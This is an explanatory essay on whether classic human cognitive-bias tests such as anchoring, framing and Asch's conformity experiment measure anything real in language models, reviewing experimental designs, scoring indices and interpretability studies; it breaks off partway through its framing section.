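# Do tests of human cognitive bias measure anything in language models?

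## Three classic bias tests and how they are given to language models

A cognitive bias is a systematic way in which people's judgements depart from some standard of sound reasoning. Three well-known examples are anchoring, framing and conformity. In anchoring, a number with no bearing on a question affects people's answers to it. In framing, people choose differently when only the wording of the options has changed. In conformity, a person adopts a majority's answer even when it is plainly wrong.

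The classic bias tests use short tasks that are easy to type into a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, which can use this ability to answer questions. Many researchers have done this since 2022. When the model's answers shift as people's did, they often report that the model is subject to anchoring or framing, as if the test measured the same thing in the model as in people.

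When a model's answer moves toward an irrelevant number, it is not obvious what the experimenter has measured. It could be a weakness of judgement like the human one, a habit of reusing numbers from the prompt (the text that a user submits), or a memory of an experiment that many textbooks describe.

### The experiments on people

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known anchoring experiment in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Each participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The group that got a 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and the group that got a 65 gave a median of 45%. The number had no bearing on the United Nations, and the participants had watched it come from a wheel.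 Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number at hand and stop adjusting it too soon.

The standard test of framing is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave to university students in a classroom. The students read that a disease would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these, 72% took the sure option. Another 155 students chose between the same options described as deaths. Either 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 do. Only 22% of this group took the sure option. Saving 200 of the 600 is the same outcome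 as losing 400, so the two groups faced the same choice, and the expected number of survivors is 200 under every option. Preferring either the sure option or the gamble is defensible, but it is much harder to defend a preference that changes when the same outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved.

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), a student sat in a room with six to eight others and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. People who did the task alone erred less than 1% of the time, but the 123 participants followed the wrong majority in 36.8% of their answers. The error rate was 3.6% with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, and larger majorities hardly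 increased it further. When one other person in the room answered truthfully, participants made about a quarter as many errors as usual.

Asch put every participant through 12 critical trials, so he could also score each person individually. About a quarter never yielded, some yielded nearly always, and people mostly continued as they had begun. The wheel and disease experiments don't allow individual scores, because each participant saw only one number for a given question, or one wording of the problem, and nobody knows how that person would have answered after seeing the other. These two experiments measure a bias effect, the average shift that a cue causes across a group. A susceptibility score measures how strongly one person or one model shows the effect. For individual people, such scores can be unreliable even when the group effect is solid.

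### From questionnaire to prompt

Binz and Schulz were among the first to run these tests on a language model, in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), which *PNAS* published in 2023. They pasted twelve textbook vignettes, short descriptions of an imagined situation followed by a question, into OpenAI's GPT-3. It answered six correctly and made mistakes that people commonly make on the other six. On pairs of gambles taken from Kahneman and Tversky's earlier research, GPT-3 showed three human biases, including framing, out of six tested.

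Yet Binz and Schulz did not conclude that GPT-3 could pass for a human participant. These vignettes, or similar ones, were probably in its training data, a problem called contamination. Small changes to the vignettes also led it to wrong answers. One vignette asks which of four cards, marked A, K, 4 and 7, a person must turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 gave the correct answer, A and 7, which most people miss. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in another order, it chose A and K.

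A faithfully transcribed question can still make a poor test. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave the United Nations question to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, with 95 as the anchor. Bard first answered 54%, apparently because 54 African countries are members, and answered 28% in a retest months later. Talboy and Fuller marked both answers wrong, reasoning that the correct answer is 100% because every African country belongs to the United Nations. But 28% is right if the question is about the share of the organisation's 193 members that are African, and that reading fits the human medians of 25 and 45 far better. The test also had no second group with a low anchor, so it could not have revealed a shift in either direction.

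Later designs are more careful, and they show how much an experimenter has to decide. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) replaces the wheel with a sentence: "The roulette wheel landed on 10." The comparison and the request for a best guess follow, and a second version uses 65 instead of 10. The human participants in the original study saw for themselves that the number was random, but the model receives the number as text, just as it receives the question. People usually have a reason for putting text next to a question, and a model trained on ordinary text may well treat the number as if it were there for a reason.

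The disease problem is already text, so it needs the least adaptation, but researchers must still decide whether to put both wordings in one prompt. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) used a related pair of questions about gambles that Kahneman and Tversky had described once as gains and once as losses. They put both questions in a single prompt, with an instruction to treat each scenario separately, because the same people had answered both in the original study. Two different groups answered the disease problem, so two separate prompts match the original more closely.

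Asch's experiment has to be completely rebuilt for language models. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) replaced the room with a shared transcript in which five scripted participants give the same wrong answer before the model's turn, and replaced the drawn lines with a text version of the task. This version keeps the unanimous majority but loses the faces, the public announcement and the evidence of one's own eyes.

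Some researchers leave the originals behind altogether. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used 30 scenarios about managerial decisions, five for each of six biases. Every scenario has a control version and a treatment version that adds the biasing cue, and the model answers both on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The score for a scenario is

s = k × (mean answer with the cue − mean answer without it) / (n − 1),

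where n is the number of options and k is +1 or −1, depending on which way the cue moves people. If the average answer on an 11-point scale goes from option 4 to option 6, and people would move in that direction too, the score is 0.2. A negative score means that the cue pushed the model the opposite way.

### Which model, and what counts as a participant

The word "model" covers several kinds of system. A base model has only learned to predict text (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). Given a question, it continues the text, perhaps with an answer and perhaps with another question. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow requests, using examples written by people or people's ratings of its output. Most public chatbots are of this kind. A reasoning model also produces intermediate text before it answers. A bias found in one kind may not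 appear in another, because the later training changes how a model responds to questions.

Setting a limit on reasoning doesn't always control how much a model reasons. Kraishan requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and counted how many the models used. GPT-5.1 averaged between 116 and 118 at every limit. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of its calls. A study that reports only the requested setting may therefore compare conditions that hardly differ.

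It is harder to decide what should stand in for the participants. The most common solution is to ask one model the same question many times. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is; at zero the model gives essentially the same answer every time, and above zero the answers vary. Bini and colleagues collected 100 responses per question at a temperature of 0.5 from each of twelve models released in 2023 and 2024, and counted each response as one participant. This is convenient, but the analogy is weak because people differ in what they know and how they think, while one model's responses to the same question differ only by chance. The experimenter can also make those responses more or less alike by changing the temperature.

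In the false-consensus test, each respondent states a preference and guesses how many others share it. People tend to guess too high. Bose ran the test on repeated samples from a single model, and the guesses were too low by 3.8 to 18.5 points. This apparent reversal of the human bias was a by-product of using one model as its own population, because the samples agreed with one another far more than people do.

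Kraishan addresses this problem by counting scenarios instead of calls. The study made 12,350 calls, but its main comparisons treat the 30 scenarios as the independent observations, which is a more accurate count of the independent evidence. Another option is to avoid sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of each answer from 0% to 100% and took the weighted average, once under the low anchor and once under the high one. This requires access to the probabilities, and the six models in the study were small and old even in 2025. The largest was Meta's Llama-2-7B, and the others were Phi-2, Gemma-2B, Falcon-RW-1B, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M. A third option is to treat whole models as the respondents, which comes closest to a sample of people. But a dozen models from four companies is a small sample, and some of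 them are closely related, since Gemini 1.5 Flash is a compressed version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Four things a shift might show

A construct is a property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from responses. They infer susceptibility to anchoring, for example, from shifts in people's estimates. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is consistent rather than noise. The *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describes it as the consistency of measurements when the testing procedure is repeated. Asch's participants showed consistency by mostly sticking to the course they had taken. Repeating an identical prompt is a weak check of a model's reliability, because the answer will hardly vary at temperature zero, yet the score may still drop sharply when somebody rewords the question.

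Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of a given construct. It applies to the interpretation rather than the test, so the same score can support one interpretation and not another. For example, in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (July 2026), models counted errors in passages, with or without a suggested count in the prompt. On the study's index of sensitivity to a count that was too low, GPT-5.4 scored 1.928, while Gemini 3.1 never scored above 0.120 under any suggestion. The index is an adequate measure of how far the answers moved, but Gemini 3.1's low score may reflect poor counting as much as resistance to anchoring, because the model still reported too few errors when the prompt supplied a count.

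Suppose a researcher asks a model what share of households in a certain town own a bicycle. The prompt mentions that a numbered wheel stopped at 10 in 100 runs and at 65 in another 100, but is otherwise identical. The answers average 31% in the runs that mention 10 and 44% in those that mention 65.

The behavioural claim is that, under the stated prompts, the model's answers shift when this cue changes, here by 13 points. To support it, the researcher must show that the difference exceeds the noise between runs, and should try other wordings before generalising beyond this prompt. The claim is modest, but it matters to anyone who relies on the model for estimates.

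The predictive claim is that the score forecasts how the model behaves in other tasks, such as whether an outdated budget figure left in a document will shift its cost estimates toward that figure. This can be true even if no one knows why. To establish it, a researcher has to give the budget task to several models that score differently on the bicycle question, and find that the models most affected by the wheel are also the most affected by the old budget.

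Under the same-construct claim, the model's 13-point shift measures the same property as the 20-point shift Tversky and Kahneman found in people. Anyone who calls the model "less anchored than humans" because 13 is smaller than 20 has already assumed this. Valencia-Clavijo found a median shift of 7.17 points on questions modelled on the original, but offered the human figure only as historical context because the two numbers summarise different things. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) use the term "machine psychology" for the study of models through behavioural experiments of this kind, a practice whose value is disputed. In *Machine Psychology*, they ask whether a behaviour reliably implies the construct behind it, and look to well-designed controls for an answer. When Ye and colleagues write about models, they use "construct" to mean only a systematic pattern of responses, not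 anything underneath it. By that definition, a stable shift is the construct, and the same-construct claim loses most of its content.

The same-mechanism claim, the strongest of the claims, is that a similar process produces the shift in people and in models. It does not follow from the same-construct claim. A mercury thermometer and an infrared one, for example, measure the same property by different processes. If people are anchored because they adjust too little from a starting value, then a model shares the mechanism only if its computation contains something like a starting value and an adjustment, and 200 answers about bicycles cannot show whether it does. Even people can give the same answer for different reasons. When Asch interviewed the participants who had yielded, some had concluded that the group was right and they were wrong, while others had gone along to avoid spoiling his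 results.

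## Anchoring: when a number in the prompt moves an estimate

Anchoring occurs when an estimate moves toward a number that carries no information about the quantity being estimated. Experiments on language models often use numbers that do carry such information, so a number in the prompt can change the answer for reasons other than bias.

A model that forecasts a share price should take last week's price into account, which is a reasonable use of a hint even when the hint misleads. A model may also return 65 simply because it is the most recent number in the prompt, without forming any estimate that the number could influence. Asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords implies that 2,500 is plausible, and a respondent who knows nothing about fjords has no better evidence. Tversky and Kahneman ruled out that inference for their participants by using a wheel to produce the number,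 but someone writing a prompt can only tell the model that the number is random.

### The anchoring index

Psychologists often express the strength of the effect as an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

In the United Nations experiment, the medians were 45 and 25 and the anchors were 65 and 10, so the index is 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor makes no difference, 1 means the estimates move as far as the anchors do, and a negative index means they move the opposite way. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reports that human experiments typically give values around 0.4 to 0.6.

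An index built on averages can hide copying. Valencia-Clavijo found a median shift of 7.17 points in six small models, with anchors 55 points apart, which corresponds to an index of 0.13. But a model that repeated the anchor in 13% of its answers and ignored it otherwise would have the same index, since 0.13 × 55 is 7.15. Medians of individual answers are less sensitive to this, because a minority of copied answers barely moves the middle one. Valencia-Clavijo's figures are based on probability-weighted averages, so the full distribution of answers is more informative here than the index.

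### Why people anchor

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people stop adjusting too soon. If they are right, people who think harder or have more reason to be accurate should adjust further and be less anchored. The evidence for this is weak. Paying people for accuracy made no difference in the original experiment, and later work on incentives and warnings, summarised by Huang and colleagues, found no reliable reduction in anchoring.

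In 1997, Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different account, called selective accessibility. To decide whether the African share of the United Nations is above or below 65%, a person briefly considers the possibility that it is about 65% and recalls facts that fit, such as that Africa is large and has many small states. Those facts are still in mind when the person is asked for an estimate. If this account is right, extra effort should not help much, since the person is already reasoning sensibly from a skewed sample of memories. The comparison question should matter a great deal because it prompts the person to recall those facts, and a number that the person never compares with the quantity should have little effect.

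According to the scale distortion account, an anchor changes what the numbers on the response scale seem to mean without changing people's beliefs. A figure of 30% looks smaller to someone who has just thought about 65% than to someone who has just thought about 10%, so the two will write down different percentages even if both have the same impression of "a fair number of countries". One way to test this is to ask for the answer in another form, such as by having people name another group of countries of about the same size. The anchoring effect should then disappear, whereas it would remain if the anchor had distorted recall.

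Finally, anchoring may be a rational use of limited effort. Each further step away from the anchor takes time and improves accuracy less than the step before, so at some point it is sensible to stop and accept the remaining error. This account predicts more anchoring under time pressure or mental load and less when mistakes matter more. Insufficient adjustment predicts most of the same effects, and neither account easily explains the payment result. The rational account also predicts that the size of the bias should depend on how long each step takes and how much errors matter.

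### Numbers that carry information

Several of the best-known results on models come from anchors that a sensible forecaster would use. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions from an online forecasting game, repeating each question 30 times per condition. One question asks for Tesla's share price on the following Tuesday. Every version of the prompt gives the price a week earlier, $334.34. One version adds that day's low, $326.00, and another its high, $343.55. Other questions add a forecast by a named player, such as 60°F or 76°F for the temperature in Ottawa.

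Only 11 of the 162 comparisons went against the direction of the hints. Telling the models to ignore the hint, or to reason step by step, did not remove the effect. This is very strong evidence that the models use what they read, but much weaker evidence of bias, because a forecaster who learns only the low figure has some reason to estimate lower than one who learns only the high figure. Showing anchoring would require a standard for how much lower is justified, and the design has none.

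The same difficulty arises in bargaining. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate over 161 items from an online marketplace, with 322 simulated negotiations per condition. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target price. They scored each deal by the seller's utility, which is 1 when the seller gets its target price and 0 at an assumed minimum. The instruction raised GPT-4o's average from 0.61 to 0.98. If the seller wants $200 and the buyer wants to pay $100, that raises the price from about $173 to about $199. The increase was larger for GPT-4 (0.37 to 0.91) and Llama 3 70B (0.15 to 0.78). Warning the buyer about the tactic lowered GPT-4o's average only to 0.92.

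Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, an opening price tells the buyer something about what the seller will accept. The instruction may also make the seller bargain harder throughout, so a higher final price need not mean that the buyer's valuation has moved. Takenami and colleagues found that the reasoning models o1 and QwQ were less affected as buyers. This result is equally consistent with deliberation weakening anchoring and with these models being better negotiators.

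### Numbers that carry none

Huang and colleagues wrote 100 questions, trying to choose facts that models would not know, such as how far the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. In 60 of the questions, the model first says whether the quantity is higher or lower than an anchor, which lies between half and twice the true value, and then gives an estimate. The other 40 open with an unrelated number ("The slot machine stopped on 114") and have no comparison question. They tested eleven models and collected 100 answers per question in each condition, except for Qwen3-235B on the comparison questions, where the budget allowed only 30.

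| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions showing an effect | Unrelated-number questions showing an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

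The larger models and the reasoning models were less affected, especially by the unrelated numbers. But the scoring makes the results hard to interpret as anchoring. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index for each question, so shifts toward and away from the anchor both raise a model's average. For unrelated numbers, they measured how far answers with the number differed from answers without it, again regardless of direction. A pelican weighs far less than 114 kg, so anchoring should raise the estimate of its weight, but a consistent 25% drop would also count as an effect.

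The most useful comparison keeps the number the same and changes only its stated source. Jhang did this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (November 2026), using 50 factual questions, 30 of them from Huang and colleagues' set. The anchors were the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5. Jhang attributed the anchor to a random-number generator in some prompts and to a "reliable reference source" in others. Because the quantities range from small to enormous, Jhang replaced the differences in the index with differences between logarithms. If the truth is 100, the anchors are 150 and 67, and respective estimates of 110 and 95 give an index of ln(110/95) / ln(150/67), or about 0.18.

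Under random anchors, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices. The planned tests detected no effect of random anchors in Sonnet 5.5 or the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, though this does not prove that there is none. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95, meaning its estimates moved almost as far as the anchors, which looks more like copying than like a judgement influenced by the anchor. The answer format also affected the index. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34, roughly the score of the original human sample, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

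In an early study, *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) concluded that GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) did not show anchoring. They gave the model fragments of computer code that ended with a request for the length of a string of 40 to 60 punctuation marks. An earlier line contained an anchor, either between 10 and 29 or between 71 and 90. In the simplest version, the estimates averaged 41.5 after small anchors and 41.3 after large ones. When the anchor was the length of another string, the averages were 45.8 and 42.0, a small difference that is the opposite of an anchoring effect. The code contained no comparison question, so on the selective accessibility account people might not have shown much anchoring either.

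### Tracing the anchor through the model

Behavioural experiments cannot show whether a number in the prompt influences the model's whole judgement or whether the model matches the number and repeats it, so some researchers have looked for the effect in the model's computation.

Valencia-Clavijo took a first step without examining the model's internals. The prompt has four parts, any of which can be deleted: the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. For each of the eight combinations of the other three parts, Valencia-Clavijo computed how much adding the anchor changed the log-probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, and then averaged the changes. In Gemma-2B, the high anchor contributed more than the low one, in line with the upward shift in the model's estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor contributed less than the low one, even though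 the estimates usually rose. This can happen because the contribution is an average over all 101 answers, so it measures whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely. High percentages can become more likely and low ones less likely without changing that average.

Activation patching goes inside. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a set of numbers, the activations, for every word. Huang and colleagues ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, with ten questions that had already shown an effect. They first ran the normal prompt and stored all the activations. In a second run they added random noise to selected words, including the anchor, which disturbed the answer. In a third run they kept the noise but put back one stored activation, at one word and one layer. If the answer recovers, that activation carried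 something the answer depended on. They measured recovery as

D(normal, noisy) − D(normal, restored),

where D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution over answers departs from another.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle, and not clearly more than ordinary words such as the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues call the effect shallow and compare it to selective accessibility. The data support this comparison only weakly, because a helpful hint would produce much the same pattern. Restoring a word's activation in the first layers is nearly the same as restoring the word itself, so almost any word that the model uses will matter in early layers and matter less once later layers have moved the word's content elsewhere.

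*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, June 2026) uses a more closely matched control. The researchers turned 100 questions from human anchoring studies into multiple-choice items with nine numerical options, including the correct answer and both anchors. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor, and the control prompt replaced the number with a row of Xs of the same length. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, all four models shifted toward the anchor, whether it was low or high.

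To trace the effect they needed one number per prompt, and chose

m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option,

where the scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. Anchors lowered m in every model. Owusu and colleagues then treated the model as a network of components and connections. For each connection they estimated how much it contributed to the drop in m, from the change in its activation between the two prompts and the sensitivity of m to that change. They ranked the connections and checked the ranking by intervention: they ran the control prompt, left the top-ranked connections as they were, and overwrote everything else with activations from the anchored prompt. If the answer still looks like the control answer, the selected connections are the ones that matter.

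Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the best method recovered between 92% and 97% of the gap in m. Selecting whole components recovered much less, so the effect seems to lie in particular connections between components rather than in any one component. Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top 5% of connections, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Circuits transferred less reliably between base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. With low anchors, Qwen2.5-7B's own top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the gap, while the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. The effect was located in early layers in Llama and in middle to late layers in Qwen, so "shallow" describes at most one family of models.

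These results don't favour any particular explanation of anchoring in humans. Selective recall starts when someone is asked to compare the anchor with something, and these prompts don't include that step. Evidence for insufficient adjustment would be an internal estimate that starts at the anchor and moves away from it. Evidence for scale distortion would be an effect that disappears when the answer takes another form. Owusu and colleagues did not look for either kind of evidence or claim to have found it. A simpler possibility is that the circuit matches a number in the prompt to the same number among the options. That would explain why low and high anchors share a pathway, and one could test it by using 48 as the anchor when the nearest option is 49.

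In one check with two options instead of nine, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's estimates moved away from the anchor on average. Only 2% of questions showed the expected pattern in both directions, compared with 66% with nine options. This is hard to reconcile even with the matching explanation, because neither simple copying nor any of the four human accounts predicts it.

### Is anchoring unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that no amount of training could remove anchoring from the usual kind of language model. Such a model reads from left to right, and what it computes at each word can draw only on that word and the ones before it. It does so through attention, an operation that gives earlier words a positive weight. If an anchor comes before the question, then some trace of it enters the model's representation of the question. From this Wu and colleagues derive

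I(ŷ; a | q) ≥ I_min > 0.

Here ŷ is the estimate, a is the anchor and q is the question. I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the anchor from the estimate when one already knows the question.

Even if the inequality holds, it shows only that the estimate depends on the anchor. Wu and colleagues define anchoring as the expected estimate rising when the anchor rises, and their proof doesn't establish that. GPT-3's estimates in the string task satisfy the inequality even though they moved slightly in the opposite direction to the anchor, and a model whose estimates changed only in the sixth decimal place would satisfy it too.

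The derivation also has a gap, because later layers can discard what earlier layers pick up. A model could attend to every word and still answer 27 to everything because of how its last layer works. It would meet both of the theorem's assumptions, that there is some attention and that it only runs backwards, yet its answer would carry no information about the anchor. The minimum that Wu and colleagues calculate for a typical model, 3.2 nats (a unit of information), also cannot be right for an ordinary anchoring test. With two equally likely anchors, the anchor contains only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and no answer can carry more information about it than that. They describe the figure as a rough estimate, but it is more than four times the maximum.

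In twelve models of the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 generation and earlier, anchoring weakened as the anchor moved from the first to the last of eight sentences. Anyone who writes prompts could use this finding. The researchers then predicted that people would show a similar order effect, with a standardised size between 0.35 and 0.55, and reported 0.52 from 289 participants. Their "anchoring index" is the distance from the estimate to the anchor divided by the distance from the truth to the anchor, so a low value means strong anchoring. The published averages are 0.51 with the anchor first and 0.68 with the anchor last, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23. Those figures imply an effect of about 0.79, well outside the predicted range. People may well anchor more on what comes first, but the size of the effect doesn't match the theory.

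### When the model knows the answer

A model that knows that 54 of the 193 members of the United Nations are African will answer 28% whether the anchor is 10 or 65, so its anchoring index is zero. The test cannot show whether the model resists anchors, because the model was not uncertain about the answer. Shaki and colleagues recognized this problem in 2023, which is why they used strings of punctuation marks.

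A model that is more susceptible to anchors can get a lower anchoring score if it is also less uncertain. Suppose a model's estimate is a weighted average of its own best guess and the anchor, and the weight on the anchor is s × u, where s is the model's susceptibility and u its uncertainty, each between 0 and 1. The anchoring index then equals s × u. A knowledgeable model with s = 0.8 and u = 0.1 scores 0.08, while an ignorant one with s = 0.2 and u = 0.6 scores 0.12, so the knowledgeable model looks less biased even though it is four times as susceptible.

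Real comparisons face this risk. Larger models know more, so the decline down Huang and colleagues' table may reflect growing knowledge, growing resistance to anchoring, or both. They chose obscure questions, but newer models are more likely to know the answers. When Jhang screened a development set for known answers in 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the screen, and Jhang withdrew all three from the planned anchoring tests. Such questions therefore reveal least about the strongest current models.

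Removing the questions that a model answers correctly does not fully solve the problem either. In an earlier study summarised by Owusu and colleagues, Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, and remain susceptible when they are accurate but have low confidence. Confidence therefore hides the effect, rather than accuracy. A researcher who screens out correct answers will still keep the questions on which the model is confidently wrong, and will mistake the effect of that confidence for resistance to anchoring.

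A model's confidence is hard to measure, even by asking the same question many times and looking at the spread of answers. In 78 of 108 such checks by Lou and Sun, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave virtually the same number all 30 times, on matters that could not be known, such as future share prices. The prompt had supplied one relevant figure, and the models kept giving an answer based on it. Researchers can learn more when they can read the model's probabilities directly, since an anchor can raise the probability of a wrong option without changing the model's answer. Most commercial models do not give access to these probabilities.

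Questions that no one could answer are also a poor test of anchoring. If a model is asked how many households in an invented town own a bicycle, any number in the prompt might be a clue, and using it is closer to taking a hint than to making a mistake. The model also has no facts about the town to recall selectively. Anchoring can be clearly identified only when the respondent knows something relevant but not enough to answer, and the questions that meet this condition differ between models as well as between models and people. A fair comparison would choose such questions separately for each respondent and use numbers that are unmistakably random.

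Until somebody runs that comparison, the anchoring evidence supports only the behavioural claim. Estimates shift toward numbers in the prompt in many models and for many questions, though the shift is small when the numbers are plainly random and the model is among the best that Jhang tested. None of these studies checked whether models' scores on random anchors predict which models overpay in a negotiation, so the predictive claim is open. Testing the same-construct claim would require comparing people and models at equal levels of uncertainty. Researchers have so far found a route inside the models by which a number reaches the answer, but a useful hint must also travel by some such route, so this finding doesn't establish the same-mechanism claim.

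## Framing: when equivalent wordings lead to different choices

By the usual definition, given in the reference entry *Framing Effects*, a framing effect occurs when equivalent descriptions of a decision lead to systematically different choices. Someone who accepts an operation with a 90% survival rate but refuses one with a 60% rate is not showing a framing effect, because the facts differ as well as the wording. If the facts are the same, the switch violates description invariance, the rule that redescribing the same events should not change what anyone chooses. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* describes this rule as one of the least controversial principles of rational choice theory.

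A framing test fails when the two descriptions differ in content, much as an anchoring test fails when the anchor gives information about the answer. Differences in content are harder to rule out than they seem.

### Different effects under one name

The disease problem is a case of risky-choice framing, in which the wording presents a sure outcome and a gamble as gains or as losses. Attribute framing involves no gamble. For example, people who see ground beef labelled "75% lean" rate it higher than a separate group rates the same beef labelled "25% fat". A theory about attitudes to risk might explain the disease problem, but it can't explain the beef ratings.

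Researchers who study language models also use "framing" for effects that don't involve equivalent descriptions. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, September 2026) cites Tversky and Kahneman for its definition but tests something else. In one item, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the model has to identify the area of law, which is "courts". One version asks "Is this a courts question?" and another asks "Is this a consumer question?", sometimes after a premise about the person's dissatisfaction with the store. The facts of the case stay the same, but these are different questions. The correct answer is yes to the first and no to the second, so a model that answers yes to both has followed a leading question.

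That is a real weakness, and the benchmark can measure it in detail with its 54,756 questions on law, medicine, finance and robotics. Kim and colleagues ran it on nine open models and found that a model with good average accuracy could still get some phrasings of a case wrong. But the disease problem can't be scored for accuracy, because either option is defensible. A model could answer every leading question correctly and still prefer the gamble only when the outcomes are described as deaths.

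Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, had already used the term loosely in a different way. In a test they described as inspired by framing, they put an irrelevant function in front of programming problems. The accuracy of OpenAI's Codex fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the irrelevant code. The added function is a distraction and does not reword the problem. Sharing the name "framing" does not make any of these results a replication of another.

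### Does "200 saved" mean the same as "400 die"?

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, questions whether the two sure options are equivalent even in the original disease problem. One mentions 200 people who will be saved and leaves out the other 400. In ordinary English, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. On that reading, the sure option offers 200 survivors or more, while the gamble averages exactly 200, so the sure option is better. If "400 people will die" likewise means at least 400, the sure option leaves 200 survivors or fewer, and the gamble is better. A student who takes the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second has then chosen well both times.

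In one of Mandel's experiments, the usual effect appeared among people who took the numbers as minimums but not among those who took them as exact. A minority took them as maximums and showed the reverse effect. We would expect this pattern if the argument is right, but participants were not assigned these readings, so some may have settled on one that suited their choice.

A more direct test adds the word "exactly". With the standard wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose to save 200 people for certain and 26% chose to let 400 die for certain. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. Each group had only about 38 people, so the remaining 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points and is compatible with both no effect and the full 32-point effect. Joe and Leif (2013) repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the precise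 wording (*Exactly*, on the research blog Data Colada).

Later work varied how much information the description of each option omits. DeKay (2024) reports experiments with nine descriptions in terms of gains and nine in terms of losses, giving 81 possible pairs. Most pairs are mismatched, meaning that one description contains information the other omits. The size of the framing effect, and even its direction, depended on the pair used, and the pattern was the same in samples of 906, 521 and 1,697 people. Many of the nine matched pairs still produced a significant effect, and a follow-up reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. Unequal descriptions therefore explain some of the effect in people, but probably not all of it.

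### What the speaker's choice of words reveals

A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that framing effects count as irrational only if the frames are also "information equivalent", meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker used.

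Beef labels probably fail this condition. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the argument that "75% lean" suggests ground beef is usually less lean, while "25% fat" suggests it is usually less fatty. A shopper who doesn't know what is normal therefore learns something from the label and has a reason to rate the "lean" beef higher. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, discusses the same idea as "reference point information". The older explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations than "fat". Both accounts predict the same ratings, so the ratings alone cannot show whether the shopper made a sensible inference or reacted to a pleasant word.

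*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* extends the objection to the disease problem. The objection seems weaker there, because the students read that the figures were exact scientific estimates, and it isn't clear what else they should have concluded from a speaker's decision to mention deaths. But it does show that experimenters need to establish more than the arithmetical equivalence of the two wordings, because participants usually don't know that the wording they read was chosen by chance.

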